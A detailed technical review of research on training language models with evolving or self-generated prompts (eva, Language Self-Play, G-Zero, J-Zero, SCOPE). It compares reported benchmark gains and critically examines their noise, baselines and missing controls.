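The theory doesn't guarantee that adaptive prompts train a better responder than a fixed set does, so the two have to be compared experimentally. For general instruction following, the main evidence comes from eva (Evolving via Asymmetric Self-Play), a method from researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is the final version, presented at ICML. It describes the same method as their 2024 preprint but corrects the sign in the formula for regret and includes the KL penalty.

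### Scoring, sampling and rewriting

An offline round of eva starts with a set of prompts, usually 10,000, and a responder that has already trained on them once. The responder writes six answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The gap between the best and worst scores is used as the estimate of regret and as the prompt's weight.

The procedure then draws a quarter of the prompts at random, with probability proportional to their weights. A prompt with a gap of 4 is about twice as likely to be drawn as one with a gap of 2, and a prompt with no gap is never drawn. This selection is fairly weak, and if most prompts have similar gaps, it differs little from drawing a quarter of them uniformly at random.

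A language model rewrites each chosen prompt four times, following instructions from Evol-Instruct, which Xu and colleagues devised in 2023 to produce supervised fine-tuning examples for their WizardLM models. In each rewrite, the model either makes the prompt harder or writes a new prompt inspired by it. It can make a prompt harder by adding a constraint, asking for more depth, replacing a general term with a specific one or requiring more reasoning steps. Each rewrite starts from the previous one, so the changes accumulate.

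One example begins with a request for C# code for a distributed transaction manager (software that keeps several databases consistent), with pseudocode first and then interfaces. The first rewrite is much the same request in stiffer language, with code comments added, so it teaches the responder little new apart from coping with odd phrasing. The second also requires unit tests. The fourth is a new task that calls for a flowchart and a Java implementation of a system for managing small cloud services.

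The next training set is 80% rewrites and 20% original prompts, both sampled at random. A round of 10,000 prompts yields 2,500 chosen prompts, 10,000 rewrites, and a new set of 8,000 rewrites and 2,000 originals. The responder trains on this set with DPO or a similar algorithm, and the set can then be used to start another round.

### A generator that does not learn

The prompt generator in eva is a sampling and rewriting procedure, and no part of it is trained. Ye and colleagues considered training a generator to maximise regret directly, but they expected this to be unstable and left it to future work. The generator adapts only through its sampling weights, which change as the responder changes. The rewriting model receives no information about how the responder did on a prompt or why the prompt's gap was wide. Ye and colleagues consider this a weakness because the rewriting may lack direction.

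The procedure therefore rests on the assumption that rewrites of a wide-gap prompt will also have wide gaps. In 2022, Parker-Holder and colleagues published an earlier method for training agents in simulated environments that also edited high-regret environments, but it measured the regret of each edited version and kept only those with high regret. Offline eva has no such filter and picks among the rewrites at random.

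It is also unclear how much of this is self-play. In their software settings, Ye and colleagues list both Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much stronger Google model, and Gemma-2-9B-it, which is also their responder, as default rewriting models. They don't say which one they used for which results. *PopuLoRA* (2026), a paper on self-play for reasoning tasks, describes eva as using one model in both roles. If Gemini did the rewriting, some of the benefit may come from its skill at writing prompts, though the gap signal would still come from the responder.

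### The online version and its buffer

In offline training, the gaps become outdated because the responder changes as it trains on a set of 10,000 prompts. The online version rewrites prompts after every batch of eight and stores the rewrites in a prioritised buffer of 3,200 prompts. It samples prompts with wide gaps from this buffer more often.

During the warm-up phase at the start of training, every batch comes from the original prompts. After each batch, the rewriting model writes four versions of each of the four prompts with the widest gaps, and all sixteen enter the buffer. At that rate the buffer is full after 200 batches, though the paper's appendix gives the number as 400.

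In the mix-up phase, half of each batch comes from the buffer and half from the original prompts. New rewrites replace the prompts the responder has just trained on and the oldest ones, so the buffer stays the same size. The bootstrap phase begins when the original prompts run out. All eight prompts in each batch then come from the buffer, and the four with the widest gaps yield two rewrites each, which replace the eight just used.

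For the online runs, Ye and colleagues also tried a more selective way of rewriting prompts. The model writes several versions of a prompt by following randomly chosen instructions, such as adopting another user's persona or moving the idea to a different field. A scorer then picks the best version based on complexity and quality, and the model rewrites that version in the next round. The instructions require prompts that a human could understand and answer and that sound like a real user wrote them.

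### Results against new human prompts

The responder in all the main experiments is Gemma-2-9B-it, an open Google model that already follows instructions well. The prompts come from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 mostly human-written prompts, and the default reward model is ArmoRM-8B. GPT-4 Turbo is the judge on the benchmarks.

For each offline algorithm, Ye and colleagues report three models. The first trained for one round on 10,000 human prompts. The other two also trained for a second round, one on prompts that eva generated from those 10,000 and the other on 10,000 more human prompts from UltraFeedback. These two models trained for the same number of rounds on the same number of prompts, so comparing them is the controlled test of evolved against human prompts.

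The experiments compared evolving and fixed prompts using DPO and three related methods: SPPO, SimPO and ORPO. SPPO uses a reward model that compares answers in pairs, while SimPO and ORPO don't use a reference model. Before this training, Gemma scored 41.3% on Arena-Hard and 47.11% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

| Algorithm | Arena-Hard, one round | Arena-Hard, then evolved prompts | Arena-Hard, then new human prompts | AlpacaEval 2 (length-corrected), one round | AlpacaEval 2, then evolved prompts | AlpacaEval 2, then new human prompts |
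|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6 | 60.1 | 59.8 | 55.01 | 55.35 | 55.74 |
| SPPO | 55.7 | 58.9 | 57.7 | 51.58 | 51.86 | 51.78 |
| SimPO | 52.3 | 60.7 | 54.6 | 54.29 | 55.85 | 54.40 |
| ORPO | 54.8 | 60.3 | 57.2 | 52.17 | 54.39 | 54.00 |

The abstract gives the DPO result as a rise from 51.6% to 60.1%. That compares a model after two rounds with a model after one. A second round on ordinary human prompts gets to 59.8%, so what the evolved prompts add over human ones is 0.3 points. (In the text they quote a DPO gain of 10.6%, which matches the result after three rounds of eva, 62.2%.)

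Evolved prompts are further ahead with the other algorithms, by 1.2 points with SPPO, 3.1 with ORPO and 6.1 with SimPO. The SimPO lead is largely due to a weak human-prompt run. A second round on human prompts added 8.2 points with DPO but only 2.3 with SimPO, while the evolved-prompt models all finished between 58.9% and 60.7%. Across the table, evolved prompts did at least about as well as new human prompts. This matters more to a developer who has run out of good prompts than to one with a large supply of real user requests.

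The online experiments use RLOO and OAIF. RLOO samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each for how far its score exceeds the average of the others. OAIF is in effect DPO on answers from the current responder.

| Training prompts | RLOO, Arena-Hard | OAIF, Arena-Hard | RLOO, AlpacaEval 2 (length-corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 human | 52.6 | 52.1 | 54.23 |
| 10,000 with eva | 57.3 | 55.0 | 55.02 |
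| 20,000 with eva | 60.5 | 60.4 | 57.10 |
| 30,000 with eva | 62.4 | 61.7 | 61.04 |
| 60,000 human | 62.7 | not reported | 62.91 |

The RLOO gain in the abstract, from 52.6% to 62.4%, compares eva trained on 30,000 prompts with a baseline trained on 10,000. When both train on 10,000, the gain is 4.7 points. Judging by how the buffer works, around 60% of eva's prompts in that second comparison are still the original human ones, so the gain, if real, comes from about 4,000 rewritten prompts.

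The longest eva run uses 10,000 human prompts and 20,000 rewrites, and it nearly matches the run with 60,000 human prompts on Arena-Hard. The table has no run with 30,000 human prompts, so it doesn't show how many human prompts the rewrites save. Gains usually shrink as prompts are added, so a run with 30,000 human prompts might also have come close to 62.7%. On AlpacaEval 2, the run with 60,000 human prompts leads by nearly two points.

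### Decomposing the DPO gain

For offline DPO, Ye and colleagues tested many variants of the second round, all starting from the same model, which scored 51.6% on Arena-Hard.

| Second round of DPO | Arena-Hard | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompts, sampled by gap, no rewriting | 55.3 | 3.7 |
| Old prompts, widest gaps, no rewriting | 56.1 | 4.5 |
| Rewrites of prompts chosen uniformly | 57.5 | 5.9 |
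| Rewrites, favouring high variance of scores | 54.8 | 3.2 |
| Rewrites, favouring high average score | 58.5 | 6.9 |
| Rewrites, favouring low average score | 56.7 | 5.1 |
| Rewrites, favouring narrow gaps (inverted signal) | 52.3 | 0.7 |
| Rewrites of the prompts with the widest gaps | 59.5 | 7.9 |
| Rewrites, favouring best minus second-best score | 60.0 | 8.4 |
| Rewrites, favouring best minus average score | 60.0 | 8.4 |
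| Rewrites, favouring best minus worst score (the default) | 60.1 | 8.5 |

Rewriting prompts chosen uniformly gives 5.9 of the 8.5 points, and using the gap signal to choose them adds the remaining 2.6. Most of the gain therefore comes from a second round of training on new prompts rather than from choosing which prompts to rewrite.

Even the 5.9 points combine the effect of new prompts with that of a second round of training, which helps somewhat whatever the prompts are. A second round on old prompts without rewriting gives 3.7 to 4.5 points, but those runs used only the selected subset, a quarter of the prompts under the default settings, so they also had fewer prompts. The natural control is a second round on all 10,000 old prompts. Ye and colleagues plot a run of that kind over several rounds and report that it never catches up with eva, but the tables give no figure for it.

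Rewrites of uniformly chosen prompts also did worse than new human prompts, scoring 57.5% against 59.8%. On these figures, a developer who only asked a model to elaborate on existing prompts would lose about two points compared with collecting new ones, and the gap signal makes up that loss.

The choice of rewriting instructions matters about as much as the signal. The same procedure scored 57.2% with Self-Instruct, which writes each variation independently instead of building on the last. It scored 58.7% with instructions to improve a prompt's quality and 60.6% with instructions to increase its complexity. In a further experiment, the prompts stayed the same but the responder rewrote its preferred answers before training to make them more helpful and detailed, which raised the score from 60.1% to 61.9%.

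As evidence that eva creates a curriculum, Ye and colleagues had a Gemini model rate samples of 10,000 prompts from one to five. Average complexity rose from 2.90 for the original prompts to 3.84 after one round and 3.98 after three, and average quality rose from 3.18 to 3.73. Since the prompts were rewritten with instructions to make them harder, the jump in complexity would probably appear with uniform selection as well. The topics also shifted towards maths and coding over the rounds, which could reflect the gap signal, but Ye and colleagues don't show the topic mix for uniformly chosen prompts.

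### How much of this is noise

Arena-Hard has 500 questions. If each is a plain win or loss and the true win rate is 60%, the standard error of the score is $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/500}$, or 2.2 points. The judge compares each pair of answers twice and can call a tie, so the actual standard error is somewhat lower, perhaps 1.5 to 2 points. A difference between two models includes the error in both scores, though some of it cancels because they answer the same questions. A reasonable guess for the standard error of a difference is 2 to 3 points, so a difference should be about 4 to 6 points before anyone rules out luck.

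The 8.5-point gain from a second round passes this test easily. The 0.3-point lead of evolved over human prompts with DPO is effectively a tie, and neither the 1.2-point lead with SPPO nor the 3.1-point lead with ORPO is convincing alone. The 6.1-point lead with SimPO probably reflects a real difference between those two models. Evolved prompts beat human prompts on Arena-Hard with all four algorithms, which would happen one time in sixteen if each comparison were a coin toss. But the four comparisons share a base model, a pool of prompts and the test questions, so they provide less evidence than four independent trials would.

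All this accounts only for chance in which questions are on the test. Training adds randomness through the answers the responder samples, the prompts the procedure draws and the rewrites it gets back. Ye and colleagues report a single random seed, 42, and their tables give one number per model with no error bars, so readers can't tell how much a second run of the same recipe would differ from the first.

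If the gap between the highest and lowest of six scores is $R$, their standard deviation must be between $0.29R$ and $0.5R$. A prompt with a gap of 6 therefore always has a larger variance than a prompt with a gap of 3. Weighting by the gap and weighting by the variance should favour much the same prompts, yet weighting by the gap scored 60.1% and weighting by the variance scored 54.8%.

Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to a weak correlation between the two measures across prompts. Given the bounds on six scores, a weak correlation is possible if most prompts have similar gaps, but then weighting by the gap would be close to uniform sampling and could help little. Alternatively, they may have computed the variance in some other way.

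The two schemes differ mainly in how sharply they favor wide gaps. Variance grows with the square of the gap, so a gap twice as wide makes a prompt about four times as likely to come up, compared with twice as likely under the default. Sharper selection might concentrate training on too few kinds of prompt, but this probably doesn't explain the variance run's poor result, because taking the widest gaps outright is sharper still and scored 59.5%. Using the difference between the best and second-best scores, which depends on only two of the six scores and is much noisier than the full gap, scored 60.0%. The variance run most likely went badly for reasons unrelated to variance. If a run can lose several points that way, the 2.6-point gain credited to the signal could also be luck.

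The inverted signal gives firmer evidence. Favouring narrow gaps scored 52.3%, 7.8 points below the default and barely above the starting model. Models learn little from the preference pairs that narrow-gap prompts yield, and the result suggests that rewrites inherit some of this problem from their seeds. It also fits with *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025), where the hardest quarter of a prompt pool trained models less well than the easier prompts did. Avoiding prompts that models learn nothing from seems to matter, but it is still unclear whether favouring the widest gaps beats choosing at random.

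### Answer length, other benchmarks and the reward model

With DPO, the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 55.01% to 55.35%, well within the standard error of about 1.7 points on the test's 805 questions. The uncorrected score rose from 51.68% to 55.53%. Most of that gain thus comes from longer answers, which the GPT-4 judge tends to favour.

The standard Arena-Hard score does not correct for answer length. Average answer length on the benchmark, presumably in tokens, rose from 651 after one round to 733 after the round with eva, even though the DPO runs included a loss term that penalises length. The model trained on new human prompts averaged 718. Length therefore can't explain why evolved and human prompts tied, but it may explain part of the roughly eight points that both gained over the first round.

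SimPO and ORPO gained more on the corrected AlpacaEval score, 1.6 and 2.2 points respectively, and the longest online run with RLOO gained 6.8. The online result is the best evidence that eva's gains don't come only from longer responses, although tripling the training should bring some improvement by itself.

The results on MT-Bench are more consistent. Evolved prompts helped mainly on the second turn, where the user follows up on the first answer. The DPO model's second-turn grade rose from 8.32 to 8.75 with evolved prompts and to 8.39 with new human prompts, and the other three algorithms show the same order. In one example, the user asks for the remainder when twice a number is divided by 4, given that the number leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 10. The model trained with eva correctly answers 0 and gets the follow-up right, while the model trained with only the first round of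 DPO gets both wrong.

Ye and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that the rewrites resemble second-turn questions. With 80 questions, a rise of 0.43 in the average grade is about 34 points in total, so seven-point improvements on five questions would be enough to produce it. In the slides for their conference talk, *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving for RL of LLMs* (2025), they list extending eva to multi-turn conversations as an open question.

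Scores on tests with fixed answers barely changed after the round with eva. The DPO model scored 24.26% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, against 24.56% before, and 53.03% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, against 52.63% before. The SPPO model gained 0.6 points on GSM8K and lost 0.2 on MMLU-Pro. Ye and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that preference training did not harm other skills. But if the extra maths prompts had made the responder much better at maths, its GSM8K score should have risen more. The improvement is mostly in how a GPT-4 judge rates open-ended answers. Ye and colleagues also compare their nine-billion-parameter model with Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it matches on Arena-Hard but not on everything else.

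The eva paper also claims that eva benefits from better reward models. Replacing ArmoRM-8B with the larger SkyworkRM-27B raised the corrected AlpacaEval score from 55.35% to 56.12% and the Arena-Hard score from 60.1% to 60.3%. With SPPO, a larger pairwise reward model raised them from 51.86% to 52.71% and from 58.9% to 60.2%. These gains are small compared with the sampling error. The claim may well be true, but a better reward model should improve any method that trains on its scores, because it labels the preference pairs more accurately. Without ordinary DPO or SPPO runs that use the larger reward models, the experiment can't separate eva's gain from the gain those methods would get on their own.

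### Further rounds and an unstable baseline

Ye and colleagues also ran more rounds, with different numbers of prompts per round. With 10,000 per round, DPO on fresh human prompts scored 51.6%, 59.8% and 61.2% over three rounds. Three rounds of eva after the same first round scored 60.1%, 62.0% and 62.2%. Eva led human prompts by 0.3 points in the second round overall and 0.8 in the third, both well within the noise, and its last round added only 0.2 points.

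They suggest several reasons why the gains fade. The offline answers may grow less useful as training goes on, and the network may lose some of its ability to learn. The responder may also be too weak to write good answers to the hardest rewrites, and the reward model may score those prompts less reliably. None of the experiments distinguishes between these explanations.

With 20,000 prompts per round, the human-prompt run scored 53.2% after one round, 47.0% after two and 46.8% after three, while eva went from 59.5% to 60.0% to 61.4%. Evolved prompts therefore led by 13 points after the second round. But with 10,000 prompts per round, a second round on new human prompts had added 8.2 points, and it's hard to see why 20,000 prompts from the same collection should subtract 6.2. Ye and colleagues write that they had no time for an extensive search over training settings. Settings that suited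 10,000 prompts may have been wrong for 20,000, in which case a developer who tuned them would not see the drop.

A single round on all 60,000 human prompts reached 58.9%, lower than the result of two rounds on 10,000 prompts each. Sampling fresh answers from an improved responder seems to help more than adding prompts to a single round. One round of eva on top of the 60,000-prompt model raised the result to 59.6%, and a second raised it to 61.9%.

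The consistency of eva across these runs is better evidence for it than its lead in any one of them. Across all three set sizes, every model that had at least one round of eva scored between 59.5% and 62.2%, while the human-prompt runs ranged from 46.8% to 61.2%. A method that works without careful tuning is useful even if its best result is no better. But the researchers who invented eva had a strong incentive to find settings that suited it, and they may have given the human-prompt runs less attention.

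An independent replication would settle much of this, but none appears to have been published by October 2026. *PopuLoRA* discusses eva as related work but doesn't rerun it. In 2024 eva's researchers wrote that they hoped to release their code, data and models once they had approval, and offered to help others reimplement the method. Anyone who rebuilds it from the written description will have to guess which model rewrote the prompts for which result, and will need several seeds per variant to find out whether the gap signal really adds 2.6 points.

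## Training a prompt generator from no prompt data

eva does not train the model that rewrites prompts, and it needs thousands of human prompts to start. Several research groups have since tried to do without those prompts by training the prompt generator with reinforcement learning and giving it only an instruction to write prompts. The "zero data" in their papers' titles refers only to this stage of training. The starting model has already been trained on a great deal of human text, and the reward model, if there is one, brings human preferences into the self-play.

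### One model in both roles

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues at Meta and UC Berkeley, 2025) describes the simplest version, which uses a single model for both roles. The model is the prompt generator when it is instructed to write one input that would stress-test another language agent, and the responder when it isn't.

In each training step, the generator writes $N$ prompts and the responder writes $G$ answers to each. A reward model gives answer $a_i^j$ to prompt $q_i$ the score $R(q_i,a_i^j)$. The algorithm then takes two averages:

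$$V(q_i)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R(q_i,a_i^j),\qquad V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}V(q_i)$$

It uses these to compute an advantage for each piece of text. Training makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely.

$$A_{\text{responder}}=R(q_i,a_i^j)-V(q_i),\qquad A_{\text{generator}}=V-V(q_i)$$

The responder's half is a form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. The generator's half applies the same idea to prompts, so a prompt does well if the responder scores worse on it than on the other prompts in the batch. Here is a small case with three prompts and four answers each, where $V$ is 5:

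| Prompt | Scores of the four answers | $V(q)$ | Responder's advantages | Generator's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 9, 7, 8 | 8 | 0, +1, −1, 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 2, 6, 3, 5 | 4 | −2, +2, −1, +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +2 |

The responder learns most from prompt 2, where its answers differ most, and nothing from prompt 3. But the zero-sum reward pushes the generator hardest towards prompt 3, which is the weakness the theory predicts.

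Each role's loss also includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. For the generator, the penalty keeps prompts close to what the starting model might write, and Kuba and colleagues say it prevents meaningless strings. Training adds the two losses, with a weight on the generator's, and updates the shared model in one gradient step.

Even so, some runs degenerated into nonsense, so the full version of the method adds a quality score. A frozen copy of the starting model rates each exchange from 0 to 7, with one point per criterion. Two criteria concern the prompt (whether the task is identifiable and whether the instruction is clear), and five concern the response. The responder's reward becomes $R+R_Q$, where $R_Q$ is the quality score. The generator's reward becomes $-V(q)+V_Q(q)$, where $V_Q(q)$ is the average quality score for that prompt. Both rewards now increase with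 quality, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

Suppose the three prompts above have average quality scores of 6, 5 and 1, with prompt 3 scoring low because it is garbled. The generator's rewards are then −2, +1 and −2, so prompt 2 ranks first. But if prompt 3 is instead a clear request for something impossible, and the responder answers it politely, its quality score might be 5. Its reward would then be +2, and it would rank first again. The quality score therefore works better against gibberish than against well-written impossible requests, such as one the generator produced after 1,000 iterations, which asked for a submarine that reaches 100 metres on one scuba tank.

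The combined reward also gives the generator an odd incentive, because it is highest when the reward model scores the answers low and the frozen model scores them high. If the two models always gave the same scores, the generator's reward would be zero for every prompt. The generator may therefore learn partly to find prompts on which the two models disagree, and the responder won't necessarily learn much from those.

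### Language Self-Play against training on Alpaca data

Kuba and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They trained a comparison model with ordinary GRPO on the Alpaca dataset and used the same reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, for all methods. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers to the AlpacaEval instructions with the original Llama model's answers. The resulting win rates are not comparable with the AlpacaEval 2 scores in the eva experiments, which used GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent.

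| Training | Starting from the original model | Starting from the GRPO model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on Alpaca data | 40.9% | (40.9% at the start) |
| Self-play, zero-sum | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with quality score | 40.6% | 43.1% |

The baseline for the 41% win rate is about 33%, because Kuba and colleagues count ties separately from wins and say that the original model wins, ties and loses against itself equally often. Counting each tie as half a win would raise that baseline to 50%.

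This makes the results hard to interpret. The evaluation sampled answers with almost no randomness, so the original model's two answers to a question are nearly identical, which makes ties more likely. A trained model words its answers differently, so ties probably become rarer whether or not the answers are better. A model exactly as good as the original that tied 20% of the time would win 40%, and all three results in the first column are close to that. Loss rates would show whether the trained models are better, but the comparison uses only win rates.

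The differences between methods are also small. The standard error is again about 1.7 points on the 805 instructions, so the three models that started from the original Llama are indistinguishable. The rise from 40.9% to 43.1%, which Kuba and colleagues call significant, is about 18 more wins.

Most of those wins come from Vicuna, a set of 80 open-ended conversational questions. The win rate there rose from 28.7% to 36.3% with zero-sum self-play and to 46.3% with the full method. The full method raised the number of wins from 23 to 37, so Vicuna accounts for 14 of the 18 extra wins, and the other 725 instructions for about four. The GRPO model's 28.7% was also below the 33% that the original model scores against itself, so part of the gain may be recovery from damage done by the Alpaca training. A gain of 14 questions in 80 is still more than chance would usually produce, though it is also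 the largest gain on any part of the test.

The full method did worse on Koala, a set of queries typical of chatbot users. Kuba and colleagues suggest that this is because the generator's prompts are orderly and structured, and they attribute the gain on Vicuna to the same prompts being conversational. Both explanations are plausible, and together they mean that the responder improved on the kind of prompt the generator wrote. The generator has no information about what real users ask, so nothing corrects its prompts when they differ from real ones.

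The claim that self-play matches training on data therefore rests on one three-billion-parameter model and one dataset. Alpaca is also a weak representative of data in general. A Stanford group used an OpenAI model to generate its roughly 52,000 instructions in 2023 from 175 seed tasks, and many are short and easy. The result is closer to a tie between a model's new prompts and an older model's prompts than to a tie with human data, and it is little evidence of how self-play would compare with a good collection of user requests.

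Two controls would have helped. In the second experiment, the self-play models trained for longer than the GRPO model they started from, and a run that continued on Alpaca data would show the effect of the extra training alone. A run with an untrained generator would show whether training the generator matters, since any capable model can write prompts when asked.

### Doing without a judge

Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the reward model limits how good their responder can get. *G-Zero*, a method from May 2026, removes the judge altogether. In this method, which Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, describe, the prompt generator and the responder are separate models, and the generator writes a hint along with each question. The responder first answers without the hint. The generator's reward is then

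$$\delta=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})-\log \pi(a_t\mid q,h,a_{<t})\Big],$$

where $a_t$ is the $t$-th of the answer's $T$ tokens, $a_{<t}$ is the text before it, $q$ is the question, $h$ the hint and $\pi$ the responder. The formula measures how much less likely the responder's own answer becomes once it has seen the hint. A typical $\delta$ in the training pairs was about 0.05, which means that the hint made each token about 5% less likely on average. An easy question earns little, because the hint changes nothing. The reward also subtracts penalties for long hints and repeated questions.

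The responder then answers again with the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer the hinted answer to the unhinted one. This relies on the hinted answer being better, which the method doesn't check. A misleading hint also changes the responder's probabilities, so the generator can be rewarded for producing one. The paper's theoretical guarantee assumes that most of the preference labels are right.

The measured gains are small. After two rounds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 24.12% to 27.86% on length-corrected AlpacaEval, while Qwen3-8B-Base, a model without instruction tuning, fell from 8.94% to 8.47%. Huang and colleagues compare their method with R-Zero, which trains on its own mathematical questions, but not with a model trained on a fixed set of prompts.

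### J-Zero and a judge that learns

In *J-Zero* (August 2026), Chu, Jeon and colleagues keep the judge and train it too. They argue that a fixed judge stops being useful once it can't detect the differences between the responder's answers. The earlier *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) also updates a proposer, a solver and a judge together, as one shared model, but it rewards the judge only for the format of its output, so the judge gets no signal about whether its scores are right.

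J-Zero repeats a cycle in which the generator trains for 5 steps, the responder for 15 and the judge for 8. The judge's scores run from 0 to 1. The generator's reward for a well-formed prompt is

$$r=\max\big(0,\;1-\bar r-r_{\text{rep}}\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score of the responder's answers and $r_{\text{rep}}$ is a repetition penalty. A prompt on which the responder averages 0.3 earns 0.7 before the penalty. Like the zero-sum reward, this favors impossible prompts. J-Zero deals with them at the next stage. The updated generator writes a large pool of prompts, the responder answers each one several times, and only the prompts with the widest spread of scores go into the responder's training. An impossible prompt on which every answer scores 0.1 earns the generator 0.9, but the filter should discard it.

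The filter matters more in J-Zero than it would in Language Self-Play because J-Zero uses standard GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of its group. Answers scoring 0.50 and 0.51 can therefore change the responder as much as answers scoring 0.2 and 0.8, although the smaller difference may be noise.

The judge learns from preference pairs under the Bradley–Terry rule. Letting the judge choose the better answer would be circular, so Chu and colleagues build pairs in which they expect one answer to be better. In half the pairs, the preferred answer comes from the responder and the rejected one from the generator, which has had no training in answering. In the other half, the generator splits the task into three to five subtasks, the responder solves each, and the generator combines the results. The judge learns to prefer the combined answer to the one the responder writes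 in a single attempt.

To test these assumptions, Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, compare the answers in each pair. The responder beat the generator 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later on. The combined answers won only 21.1% of the time in the first iteration and less than half the time in the first three, after which their win rate rose to between 70% and 80%. With equal numbers of each kind of pair, only about 55% of the judge's labels were right in the first iteration. That is barely better than chance, so the pairs are hardly "ordered by construction" that early.

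The judge's accuracy still rose over the run, from 92.61% to 93.95% on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models. On the hardest pairs, where the better answer is written more plainly than the worse one, it rose from 85.08% to 89.85%. This is good evidence that the judge did not simply learn to favor long, well-organized answers.

### What J-Zero's gains are measured against

The main tests of open-ended writing are AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and a creative-writing benchmark. Chu and colleagues average them into one score:

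| Starting model | Before | R-Zero | G-Zero | J-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 9.58 | 12.66 | 10.89 | 20.81 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 13.23 | 15.54 | 15.31 | 23.41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 16.97 | 17.05 | 16.20 | 17.32 |

On the two Qwen models, J-Zero leads R-Zero by about 8 points. On a second group of tests with checkable answers, mostly mathematics and general reasoning, its lead is 4.7 points on the smaller model and 3.6 on the larger. Chu and colleagues report that J-Zero kept improving for ten iterations, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two.

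None of the baselines trained on a fixed prompt set, so the experiments can't show whether J-Zero does better than ordinary preference training. R-Zero and G-Zero are also at a disadvantage on open-ended tasks because neither uses a reward model. J-Zero starts with an 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on a large collection of preference data. The obvious control is to run GRPO with that reward model on a few thousand ordinary prompts. Because base models have had little or no training in following instructions, this run might well produce much of J-Zero's gain on AlpacaEval, from 6.22% to 28.56% for the smaller Qwen model.

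The Llama result supports the same conclusion. J-Zero raised the model's open-ended average by only 0.35 points. This is the model Kuba and colleagues used, and it had already been instruction-tuned.

The evidence for training the judge is better. Chu and colleagues ran a version of J-Zero with a frozen judge, which kept pace with the full method for three iterations, then levelled off and finished at 16.37 on open-ended tasks, 4.4 points lower. With a smaller, 3-billion-parameter judge, the frozen version scored 19.58 and the full method 22.33, a gap of 2.8. Training the judge helped both times, but the small frozen judge beat the large frozen judge by 3.2 points, for no obvious reason. If an arbitrary choice can move the score that far, an effect of 3 to 4 points from two pairs of runs is still uncertain.

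Another reason for caution about all these baselines is that they aren't comparable across papers. Huang and colleagues found that R-Zero lowered the AlpacaEval score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 8.94% to 8.04%, while Chu and colleagues found that it raised the same model's score from 12.93% to 18.37%. Chu and colleagues used a different judge and chose each method's best checkpoint by its benchmark scores, which somewhat inflates every method's results.

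### A comparison with curated prompts

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing comparison, in a different system. It trains a generator and a responder from the same starting model and keeps a frozen copy of that model as the judge. The generator needs no prompts but does need documents, which come from English Wikipedia. It reads one, searches for more information and writes a task, such as a long question or a summary. The judge reads the document and writes a list of criteria for a good answer. The responder sees only the task and must search for the information. Its main reward is the share of criteria its answer meets.

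The generator's reward follows R-Zero's formula but replaces the responder's success rate with the average share of criteria its answers meet, so the reward is highest when that average is one half. Unlike with right-or-wrong grading, an average of one half doesn't guarantee that the answers' scores differ. Every answer might meet the same three of six criteria, and the generator would then earn the full reward for a prompt that teaches the responder nothing. J-Zero's filter avoids this because it uses the spread of scores directly.

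For the baseline, Kwan and colleagues trained the same models with GRPO on about 9,000 curated prompts, with the same judge but with criteria that stronger models had written. The scores are averages over eight open-ended benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before | Curated prompts | Generated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

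Training on generated tasks and training on curated prompts give about equal results. Some of the difference comes from creative writing, which two of the three models got worse at after training on curated prompts. On the other seven benchmarks, the generated tasks lead by 1.3 and 0.8 points on the Qwen models and trail by 1.4 on OLMo. A tie is a good result for a method that starts without prompts. It is also stronger evidence than the tie with Alpaca, because it holds for three models and against prompts chosen for this sort of task. Some of the large gains over the starting models probably come from learning to use the search tool, which both kinds of training teach.

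Kwan and colleagues also ran a control close to the one that Language Self-Play lacks. On Qwen3-8B, they froze the generator after its first iteration and kept training the responder on new tasks from it. The responder's score rose from 39.7 to 40.5 over the next two iterations, compared with 43.1 when the generator kept learning. The frozen generator's tasks became too easy, with the responder's average share of criteria met rising to 0.71, while the learning generator held it near one half. Curated prompts did slightly better than the frozen generator and slightly worse than the learning one. The experiment covers a single model, and the learning generator's 2.6-point advantage is not much larger than the unexplained swings in J-Zero's results, but the training scores at least show the mechanism working as intended.

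The judge's list of criteria mattered more than its marking. When Kwan and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the criteria with a 4-billion-parameter one, the average fell by 2.8 points. The smaller model's criteria often left out facts from the document, so almost any answer on the topic could pass. Changing the marking model from 4 to 32 billion parameters changed the average by only 0.7 points.

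*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach in which the same model writes the task, an answer and the scoring criteria, starting from ordinary pre-training text. The paper reports gains for Qwen-2.5-7B in health questions, creative writing and instruction following.

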